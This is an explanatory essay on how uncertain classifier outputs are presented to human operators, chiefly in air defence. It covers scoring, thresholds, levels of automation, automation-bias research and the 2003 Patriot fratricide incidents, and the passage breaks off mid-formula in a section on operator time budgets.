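# How Uncertain Machine Classifications Are Shown to Human Operators, and What Each Display Does to Operator Initiative

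## From classifier scores to what the operator sees

Classification software uses measurements of an object to assign it to one of a set of categories. Air-defence crews, helicopter pilots and doctors all work with such software, and in many of these settings a person decides what to do with the result. This is harder when the classification is ambiguous, meaning that more than one category remains plausible on the available data. For example, a radar return may fit a hostile fighter best but still fit an airliner fairly well.

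What the operator does next depends partly on the mode of presentation, which covers both the form in which the machine's judgement reaches the operator and what happens if the operator does nothing. The same calculation can appear as the word "hostile", as an alarm, or as three possibilities with percentages. Much of the evidence comes from aided target recognition, software that detects or classifies possible targets and leaves the decision to a person. This is part of combat identification, the wider military task of working out what an object is with enough confidence to act and, if necessary, fire. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, holds that an automated estimate must convey its uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the person fighting. How much of that a display can convey depends first on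 what the software computes.

### From measurements to scores

Detection comes first and establishes only that something is there. Later steps are progressively more specific. *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994), which simulated the targeting equipment of a US Army scout helicopter, used three of them: classification (tracked or wheeled), recognition (tank, truck, armoured personnel carrier or air-defence unit) and identification (a T-72, for example). In air defence, "identification" usually refers to allegiance as well, which may not be clear from the type of aircraft. Outside such schemes, people use "classification" loosely for everything after detection.

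The software computes a score for each candidate class. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, shows one way to do this, using four sensors with invented performance figures. Suppose an aircraft fails to answer an electronic friend-or-foe challenge. In Ralston's figures, 90 per cent of hostiles and 40 per cent of friends fail to answer, so silence is 2.25 times as likely from a hostile as from a friend. A visual observer reports "hostile", which is 5 times as likely if the aircraft is hostile. The radar recognition system returns no decision (a ratio of about 1.1), and the shared track network has no identity for the aircraft (a ratio of 3). If the sensors err independently, the ratios can be multiplied, so the four results together are about 37 times as likely from a hostile as from a friend.

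The 37 is a likelihood ratio, but it is easy to misread as a verdict that the aircraft is hostile. It means that the readings are 37 times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is not. The probability that the aircraft is hostile also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all aircraft encountered that are hostile. If that share is one in ten, the odds before any reading are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 37 gives odds of about 4 to 1, or a probability of about 80 per cent.

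Many systems produce scores that are not probabilities. *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool* (Kerns, 2007), a US Air Force thesis, uses "target likeness scores" between zero and one. Each score measures how closely an object resembles one entry in a library of known targets. The scores do not sum to one, and an object can score highly against every entry.

Most of what follows uses the example of a classifier that gives a single radar contact scores of 0.55 for hostile fighter, 0.30 for airliner and 0.15 for friendly aircraft. We assume for now that these scores are sound probabilities.

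### Declaring and declining to declare

A system makes a declaration when it turns its scores into one stated identity. The crudest rule picks the highest score, however low it is. Kerns calls this a forced decision. Under this rule, the system declares the example contact "hostile".

That word leaves out the other 45 per cent. A contact with scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 gets the same label. The operator also cannot see what makes up the remainder, which matters because a 30 per cent score for airliner is a different problem from a 30 per cent score for friendly decoy.

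Most of the algorithms that Kerns compared apply a threshold to the winning score or to its margin, and several return "Unknown" when the contact falls short. This is non-declaration, which means that a system gives no identity because no score is high enough. The system in his thesis could also match an object to "clutter" (trees, bushes, animals), in which case nothing appeared on the screen. An empty area of the screen can therefore be the result of a classification, but the operator has nothing there to prompt them to question it.

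*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the standard theory of when a classifier should abstain. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a smaller loss, λ, then stating the most probable class, with probability p, has an expected loss of 1 − p. Chow's rule is therefore to abstain whenever p is below 1 − λ. For the example contact, 1 − p is 0.45, so the system should declare a class only if leaving the operator without an answer is at least 45 per cent as bad as giving a wrong one.

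Raising the threshold generally makes the remaining declarations more accurate but leaves more objects undeclared. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, recommend plotting the error rate against the share left undeclared so that a user can choose a point on the curve. Undeclared cases in a clinic go to a specialist, whereas undeclared objects in air defence keep approaching the ship. Ralston found that his four mediocre sensors could hold the share of friends declared hostile to about 1 per cent, but at that setting only half of the true hostiles were declared hostile. Adding three more independent sensors, none of them outstanding, cut that error to about 0.2 per cent at the same detection level.

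### Three sources of ambiguity

Two classes may produce similar sensor readings. In Kerns's data, one type of tank often scored higher as clutter than as its own type, yet was hardly ever confused with a T-72. More training examples do not solve this problem. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that the measured features may not contain the information needed to tell the classes apart.

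Poor data can also produce a similar set of scores, as when the contact is far away or at a bad angle, or a sensor has failed. In these cases the distinguishing information exists but has not reached the classifier, so a second look or a few more seconds of track may settle the classification.

The third case is an object unlike anything in the training data. Military researchers call it "out-of-library". *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets* (Albrecht, 2005) includes such objects in the assessment of identification systems, because a library never covers everything that turns up. Scores that must add up to one are misleading for these objects. In the example, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 already add up to 1.00, which leaves nothing for "none of these", so an unfamiliar drone would still be scored as some mixture of fighter, airliner and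 friendly aircraft.

An operator would want to treat these cases differently but cannot tell from the three scores alone which one has occurred. Some designs separate them. *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations* uses one label for objects unlike any in the library and another for objects similar to several entries. Prediction sets, which are lists of candidate labels built to contain the true one with a chosen long-run frequency, can make a similar distinction by being empty or containing several labels.

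### Calibration and base rates

Calibration is the match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 55 per cent of the contacts to which it gives 0.55 for "hostile fighter" are hostile fighters. A classifier can rank cases well without being well calibrated. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes how naive Bayes, a common family of classifiers, tends to put cases in the right order while giving probabilities much too close to 0 or 1. An operator can use such scores fairly well to decide which contact to examine first, but will be misled by reading 0.99 as near-certainty. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors.

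A classifier's calibration also does not carry over to a population with a different base rate. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on data in which half of the contacts are hostile, and a navy then deploys it where 2 per cent are. For a contact that scores 0.55, the screen would still show 55, but the corrected probability is about 2.4 per cent. Elkan proves how to make this correction when only the base rate differs. A score of 0.55 is odds of 1.22 to 1, and moving from even prior odds to odds of 1 to 49 divides that by 49.

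Base rates also affect how likely a flagged contact is to be hostile. If 20 of 1,000 contacts are hostile, and a system flags 95 per cent of the hostile contacts and 5 per cent of the rest, it will flag 19 hostile contacts and 49 others. Only about 28 per cent of the flagged contacts will be hostile.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |
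| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of 68 flags, 19 are right, or 28 per cent, even though the system is working as specified. It correctly flags 95 per cent of the 20 positive cases, which is 19, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 negative cases, which is 49. For nine flags in ten to be right at the same detection rate, the system could wrongly flag only about two of the 980, a false-alarm rate near 0.2 per cent.

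A developer asks how often the system flags a hostile contact (95 per cent), while an operator looking at a flag asks how often flagged contacts are hostile (28 per cent). Kerns points out that the second figure can be poor when the first is good, and Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, built a method for setting thresholds that takes account of both. Only one unflagged contact in 932 is hostile, so an operator who learns to trust the absence of a flag will nearly always be right, but will have little practice at catching the exception.

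In De Maio and Becker's helicopter simulation, a looser detection threshold found more targets but produced many more false alarms. At a strict setting, the infrared-only system detected 60 per cent of targets on a scan, with 3.6 false alarms. At a looser setting, it detected 90 per cent, with 19.8 false alarms. With six real targets in view, the looser setting would find 1.8 more on average and add about 16 false alarms. Combining infrared with radar reduced the false alarms at 90 per cent detection to 4.5. De Maio and Becker chose these figures as representative inputs to the experiment, and they are not measurements of fielded equipment.

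### The cost of error sets the threshold

Where, then, should the threshold stand? Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, C_false the cost of engaging something that is not hostile, and C_miss the cost of leaving a hostile alone. Count correct decisions as costless. Engaging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Engaging is the cheaper course when

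p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the value that standard classifiers use implicitly. If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 0.9. The rule can also favour acting as if the less probable hypothesis were true. In Elkan's example, a bank sensibly refuses a large card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

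With more than two classes, each kind of wrong engagement needs its own cost in place of the single C_false. For illustration, suppose a missed hostile has a cost of 10, a downed friendly aircraft 20 and a downed airliner 100. Engaging the example contact then has an expected cost of 0.30 × 100 + 0.15 × 20, or 33, against 5.5 for holding fire. If both alternatives were instead an unmanned friendly drone with a cost of 5, engaging would have an expected cost of 2.25, against the same 5.5 for holding fire. The rule would then favor firing, although the hostile score is still 0.55. An operator who sees only the label "hostile" cannot make this comparison.

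Documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, advises setting a threshold directly from the costs only when the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful.

Ralston applied the same reasoning to five labels from a developmental system for Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system: "hostile", "unknown-assume enemy", "unknown evaluated", "unknown-assume friend" and "friend". Neutral aircraft count as friends. Under the penalties he assumed for errors, a contact needed a 90 per cent probability of being hostile to be labelled "hostile". "Unknown-assume enemy" covered roughly 41 to 90 per cent, which would include the example contact. When nine contacts in ten were friends, only about 13 per cent of true hostiles were labelled "hostile", and 65 per cent were labelled "unknown-assume enemy". When he raised the share of friends to 99 per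 cent, no combination of readings justified "hostile", because the label now required evidence with a ratio of 891 to 1 and the strongest his four sensors could jointly produce was 270 to 1. He then made hostiles as common as friends and penalised labelling a hostile "friend" as heavily as the reverse error. With the same sensors, many more combinations of readings now justified "hostile".

Whoever sets the threshold makes a value judgement before the operator sees anything. Ralston describes the costs as subjective judgements by command authorities. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) describes the costs of mislabelling hostiles and friends as difficult to quantify. Laine and Albrecht avoid stating these costs by working within limits such as a maximum acceptable error rate, but somebody still has to set those limits.

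Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) traces it to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that accepting a hypothesis always involves judging how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should supply probabilities and leave acceptance to those who must act. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus, and a doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey need the same probability but different thresholds for acting on it. Similarly, a 55 per cent chance of "hostile" may be enough to send an aircraft to look but far too low to justify launching a missile. A label shown without its probability suits only the decision its designer had in mind.

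Jeffrey's division of labour is not complete, because the scores already reflect some value judgements. Karaca argues that modellers need these to set the error costs used in training. An operator shown 0.55 can therefore make only the last judgement in the chain, but that still leaves them much more to decide than the label "hostile" does.

The example contact could reach an operator in any of these modes:

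- a locked declaration: the screen shows "hostile", which the operator cannot revise and can at most approve or veto;
- a warning or cue: an alarm sounds or a marker appears around the contact, sometimes graded by urgency;
- a suggested label, such as "hostile fighter, 55 per cent", open to correction;
- ranked options: two or three candidate identities, with or without their scores;
- the evidence itself: track, speed, altitude and transponder replies, with the label absent or secondary;
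- an approval queue: the contact is one line in a list of machine nominations that a person accepts or rejects one after another;
- a withheld or varying answer: the label stays hidden until the operator has made a judgement, or the display changes with the case.

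## What operator initiative is

The modes in that list leave the operator very different amounts of initiative. Operator initiative is the practical ability to start an inquiry, question the machine's framing and change the outcome without being prompted. How much a display leaves depends on who starts the inquiry, who sets the alternatives, and what happens if the operator does nothing.

The example contact's highest score was 0.55, for hostile fighter. If the system brings up this contact, shows only the word "hostile", and will fire in fifteen seconds unless somebody stops it, the operator can only allow the launch or block it. With the same scores, a different system could let the operator select any contact at any time, look back over its altitude and transponder replies, and enter "airliner" as a hypothesis, and fire only when ordered to. The operator would then have far more initiative.

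Many displays fall somewhere between. In the system Kerns studied, an operator might be free to query everything on the screen and still be unable to ask about a tank that the software had classified as clutter and hidden. The definition does not assume that more initiative leads to better decisions.

### Authority, responsibility and workload

An operator with a veto button and two seconds to press it has formal authority over the launch but little initiative, because that is only enough time to read a label, not to test it. A junior radar operator with no authority to fire may still exercise initiative by noticing that a supposed attacker is climbing, saying so, and changing what the captain does.

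Authority is also of little use to operators who cannot find out what is happening. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. The controllers were in charge of the plant, but no instrument showed the coolant level in the core. They inferred it from a different gauge and made the problem worse.

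Legal responsibility can be even further removed from initiative, since a ship's captain may have to answer for a missile that the ship fired while he was asleep. Making people accountable also doesn't reliably lead them to inquire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights in highly computerised cockpits, and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis of self-reports, and it may be that careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable.

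Workload is easy to confuse with initiative because a busy operator looks in control. An operator who approves a new contact every ten seconds is working hard but may have almost no initiative, while a watchkeeper on a quiet night, with every sensor available, has plenty of initiative and little to do. Too much work does reduce initiative, though, because an overloaded operator may be free to inquire but have no time to do it. Cummings and Guerlain found in 2004 that people supervising simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

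### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers usually describe the division of work between person and machine with a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for undersea robots. It has ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
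| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

Levels 2 to 4 are about who sets the alternatives, and levels 5 and 6 are about what happens if the person does nothing. The scale is much less about who starts the inquiry. The person asks for something only at level 8, after the machine has acted.

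A single number also doesn't show which parts of the process are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For the example contact, acquiring information means pointing the radar and following the track. Analysis turns the radar returns into the three scores, and perhaps into the label "hostile". Selecting a decision means choosing between firing, waiting and sending an aircraft to look, and acting means carrying out that choice.

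Suppose a warship automates the analysis completely and leaves the last two stages, decision and action, to an officer, who must decide whether to fire and then turn a key. Those two stages are manual, but the software has already removed the possibility of an airliner from what the officer sees, so the officer is deciding whether to fire at something labeled "hostile". Classification is mostly analysis, so an operator can lose a good deal of initiative before the stages people usually mean by human control.

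Even a separate level for each stage doesn't capture whether the operator can discover that a recommendation is wrong. For example, two displays at level 5 could both recommend engaging the contact and wait for approval. One has only an "approve" button and a "reject" button. The other also has the track history, the two rejected identities and a control for sending another transponder challenge, so only its operator has a way to discover the error.

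Extra detail can also give operators too much work. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One listed missile capabilities and mission requirements in detail with only light filtering, and the other used graphics and a search algorithm that narrowed the options. In preliminary trials, military users generally agreed that the detailed display required too much work, but they felt that the graphical one did not show enough to let them understand the problem fully.

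Shneiderman (2020) replaces the single scale with two, one for the level of automation and one for the level of human control, and argues that designers should aim high on both. Two scales come closer to capturing the difference between the two level-5 displays. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that outcomes probably depend on more than how people process information. If so, a system's level describes its design but is a weak basis for predicting what its crew will do.

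### Consent and exception

Levels 5 and 6 of the scale differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. At level 5, called management by consent, the machine waits for the operator's approval, while at level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. The Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, has both modes. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto.

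If the machine has declared the example contact "hostile" and a distracted operator does nothing, the expected cost, using the earlier illustrative costs, is 5.5 under consent, because the system holds fire, and 33 under exception, because it engages. For a contact with scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, holding fire has an expected cost of 9.7 and engaging 2.2, so exception is the better default. Which rule is safer depends on how sure the classification is and on which mistake is worse.

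Requiring consent guarantees that the operator acts, but not that they inquire. Pressing "approve" may take less effort than looking for a reason not to, and if an operator approves everything, the system is in effect running by exception, going ahead unless someone objects.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, in place of checking other evidence. It produces two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when people fail to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it, as when a hostile aircraft carries no flag and nobody looks at it. A commission error occurs when people follow a machine's directive without checking it, or against other evidence, as when a crew engages an airliner labelled "hostile" although its track shows it climbing along a civil route. (Research on warnings has a related pair of terms,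 compliance for acting on a signal and reliance for holding back without one.)

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues carried out the founding experiments in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

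The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The table shows the average number of correct responses, calculated from the misses and wrong responses in Skitka's report. The figure of 6.0 is the unaided group's total minus its other two results.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
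| 6 on which the aid's directive was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy as 65 per cent, but her means and totals give 59 per cent.) Aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong directives, although the same screen showed an accurate gauge or map. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong directives.

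Participants with the aid still did better overall. In the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) report that participants without automation outperformed those with it, but in the NASA figures this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and took away about 6 on the other twelve. It was therefore a net benefit unless an error on one of the twelve was more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary one. An error could plausibly be that much worse in air defence, where a wrong directive may mean a downed airliner.

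Skitka then looked for remedies in an experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every directive or telling participants that they must verify. Participants who had automation bias explained to them beforehand made fewer commission errors than those given ordinary training (2.59 compared with 3.84), but the explanation had no effect on omission errors. Such an explanation can make people more suspicious of the directives they receive, but they receive no directive on an omission trial.

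People who make commission errors may see the other evidence and discount it, or they may never look at it. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that gave participants both the computer's report and the other evidence, and stated how reliable each source was. In one, 70 students imagined that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing, and had to choose which to shut down. They generally went with the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Scenarios about a car (69 students) and a nuclear plant (61) also showed no such preference, though in both, people tended to side with whichever source recommended action. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check the other evidence.

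That fits the results, but a written scenario has no joystick to attend to, and reading the gauges takes no effort. Faulty memory is a further complication. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who believes he has seen confirming evidence has no reason to look for it, and asking him afterwards cannot establish whether he checked.

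Time pressure makes checking harder. Cummings and colleagues argue that people under pressure fall back on experience and rules of thumb, and hand decisions to automation to save mental effort. Waiting may bring better information, but it uses up the time left to act on it, so operators need a rule for when to stop looking. Such rules tend to break down under pressure. Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment by Moray and others in which people knew the best way to schedule their tasks but could not follow it once the pressure was high enough. In Cummings's work on retargeting missiles in flight, operators showed automation bias when a decision aid recommended a single course of action.

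The crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how this can happen to experienced people. The crew were late and had accepted an unfamiliar approach. The captain typed the first letter of a waypoint into the flight computer and chose the first entry on the resulting list, a waypoint 132 miles to the northeast. The aircraft turned the wrong way, and by the time the crew took manual control it was among mountains. They had full authority throughout and could have typed the whole name, but they were choosing from a list the computer had produced, and taking the first entry was quicker than questioning it.

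### When deference is sensible

One fair objection is that following a machine that is usually right is rational. The aid in Skitka's first experiment gave correct directives 94 per cent of the time. Anyone who follows such an aid will sometimes make mistakes when it is wrong, and those mistakes alone do not show bias. Checking also takes time and attention that may be more useful elsewhere.

The objection can be put as a rule. Let L be the expected loss from following the machine in a particular case, d the chance that a check would catch a mistake, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

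d × L > c.

Suppose a check catches half of all mistakes but adds 5 to the expected loss, because it gives a real attacker more time. Following the label "hostile" and engaging the example contact has an expected loss of 33. A check would reduce that by 16.5, which is more than the 5 it adds, so the operator should make it. For the contact with a score of 0.97, the expected loss is 2.2 and a check would reduce it by only 1.1, so the operator should follow the label. Over many such contacts, the operator will occasionally be wrong even though deferring to the label was sensible each time.

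Reliance is biased when it does not change when it should. A sensible operator checks more when the machine is less reliable, when a mistake would be worse, or when checking takes little effort. Skitka's scenario participants largely did check more when the machine was less reliable. The students in the simulator are harder to excuse, because they underrated the aid, estimating on average that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, well below the true figure. They also made no visible use of the attention they saved. Their tracking was not significantly better than that of the unaided group, who caught nearly all of the same events, and the two groups rated the task as equally difficult and their effort as equal. The students' best defence is that they were earning course credit and missing a gauge had no real consequences for them.

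Outside the laboratory the test is harder to apply, because operators rarely have an instrument they know is always right, and they may not have time to check. Cummings and colleagues blame automation bias for Patriot crews' failure to veto mistaken engagements in 2003, but they also say that 15 seconds was too short to sort out false targets or to establish by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. If that is right, the crews lacked initiative, because they had little chance to check anything.

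The display also matters because an operator who sees only the word "hostile" cannot tell these two contacts apart. The operator can check both or neither, and given the consequences of checking and not checking here, either choice is wrong for one of them.

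## Locked declarations

With a locked declaration, the software may change the stated identity as new data arrive, but the operator can't change it and can only approve or veto the action that follows. The lock has three strengths, shown here for the example contact, which was declared "hostile" on a score of 0.55.

| Strength of the lock | What the system does with the contact | If the operator does nothing |
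|---|---|---|
| Acts on the declaration alone | Shows "hostile" and fires | It fires |
| Acts unless vetoed | Shows "hostile" and starts a countdown | It fires |
| Waits for approval | Shows "hostile" and asks to engage | It holds fire |

Under the illustrative losses given earlier, waiting for approval is the best default for this contact, but refusing only stops the launch. An operator who suspects the contact is an airliner cannot enter "airliner", so it stays "hostile" on every screen that shares the track, and a colleague may approve the launch a minute later.

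"Lock" also has an older meaning in weapons. In tracking lock-on, a pilot or gunner picks a target, and a radar or seeker then keeps pointing at it without classifying it.

A designer can lock a declaration by leaving out the controls for questioning a label or overriding the machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard for automated systems rules this out by requiring manual override and keeping the user in command. Time pressure can have much the same effect when the controls exist but take longer to use than the operator has. The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 faced both limited controls and time pressure to some degree.

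### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot's computers classify what the radar tracks and show the result to the crew as icons on a screen (MIT Technology Review). Two soldiers sit side by side in a compartment on a truck. One uses a joystick to select a track and begin identifying it, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report on a Patriot battalion in which Riggs had been embedded. The system can wait for the crew's consent before firing (semi-automatic mode) or fire unless they veto (automatic mode). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-none, with few points at which the crew can influence the engagement.

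On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that as the aircraft began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Tornado did not reply to an electronic friend-or-foe challenge. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

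The crew could have held fire, and the board thought this would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified the track as its path changed. The board estimated that the crew had about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement, which is too short for the second challenge, and perhaps the radio call to the neighbouring battery, that a minute would allow. The board describes the crew deciding to fire and launching, which suggests that the system was waiting for their approval. If so, this was the weakest of the three locks, though training strengthened it. The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

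The evidence was also weaker than it looked, and the missile symbol showed none of its weaknesses. Patriot already used the lack of a friend-or-foe reply as one of the characteristics for classifying a track as a missile, so a crew who took it as separate confirmation would have counted the same fact twice. A friendly aircraft could also fail to reply for several reasons. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Mode 4, the encrypted signal, performed very poorly throughout the war and in many earlier exercises, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel.

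Commanders then had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check again before firing. This precaution played a part in the next accident, on 2 April.

That night a battery reported an incoming missile near Karbala, in central Iraq, where two US Navy F/A-18s were heading back to their carrier. The battalion's command centre designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also detected it and judged itself to be the target. According to the official investigation summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". Riggs's unnamed sources add that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted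 impact on the battery's own position.

The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director wanted only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it. The first available launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s.

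Patriot had data that could have exposed the mistake. According to Riggs, pressing one tab would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors had launched before anyone could look. The crew could still have aborted them in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley dismisses the recommendation as hindsight bias. US Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

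Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command, the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that the track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference, and that the interceptor searched for a nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. If he is right, the same interference may have affected both batteries' radars. Their reports would then not have been independent, and the second would have added little evidence.

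About 100 miles to the south, the other F/A-18 changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on a third battery's screen. Riggs's sources say that the officers there had orders to launch, but they were further back and had more time, so they looked at the flight data and held fire. The next day the battery nearest the front saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. This is the most useful comparison in the episode, because the software was making the same kind of error and the crews who had time, or had learned to doubt it, did not fire. However, the account relies on anonymous sources, and the battalion's data recorders were broken, so nobody can check it properly.

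Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported the remaining incident, on 24 March, in which an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery south of Najaf after the battery's radar had locked on to the jet. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy one. This incident is harder to use than the others because it is not publicly established how Patriot had classified the F-16, or what the battery's crew saw or could change. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, but this is unconfirmed.

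The F-16 incident is therefore evidence about tracking lock-on and its effect on the people being tracked. Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, describes other aircrews dropping chaff, manoeuvring hard and calling radar controllers to get Patriot to break its lock.

### How much of this was the lock?

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and only some concern the classification. The classification error originated in design: the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

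The battery's setup also contributed. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring unit. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from the wider air picture, not that it fired by itself. The board thought that access to this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

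Training made the crews less likely to question what they saw. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information did not reach operator training or procedures. The Army's Patriot community taught "trusting the system without question", and official investigators criticised its reliance on rote drills. Before the invasion, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

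An editable label alone would not have done much for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They had little evidence for a different label, no reply from the aircraft, no link to headquarters and no reason to wait. The F/A-18 shootdown is stronger evidence against locking the label. There the speed data were one tab away, but automatic mode, an ambiguous order and having only a few seconds to act together prevented anyone from using them. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found breaches of standard launch procedure. This seems to conflict with Hawley's view that the crews did what they had been trained to do, but the published summary gave no details of the breaches.

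A low error rate per sortie was enough to cause these deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But US batteries made only eleven engagements in the war, so the two mistakes were 18 per cent of them. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, and the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in the millions. Wrong declarations were also far more common than wrong launches. Riggs refers to hundreds of false missile tracks, and once, before the invasion, a contractor threw open the door of a command post and shouted "Don't shoot!" at soldiers who were watching one. Crews must have let many of these tracks pass, although some may never have met the conditions for firing. A system that acted on every declaration could well have shot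 down more aircraft.

### The time budget

The best argument for a lock is that a person may have no time to contribute anything. A missile flying at 800 metres a second and detected at 10 kilometres arrives in 12.5 seconds, and the operator does not get all of them. Suppose that the defender must destroy the missile at least 2 kilometres away, that the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and that the software takes 3 seconds to classify the track. The missile reaches the 2-kilometre point after 10 seconds, and the interceptor needs 2 seconds to get there. That leaves 5 seconds for the operator. In general, the time left is

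(D − d)/v − d/u − t,

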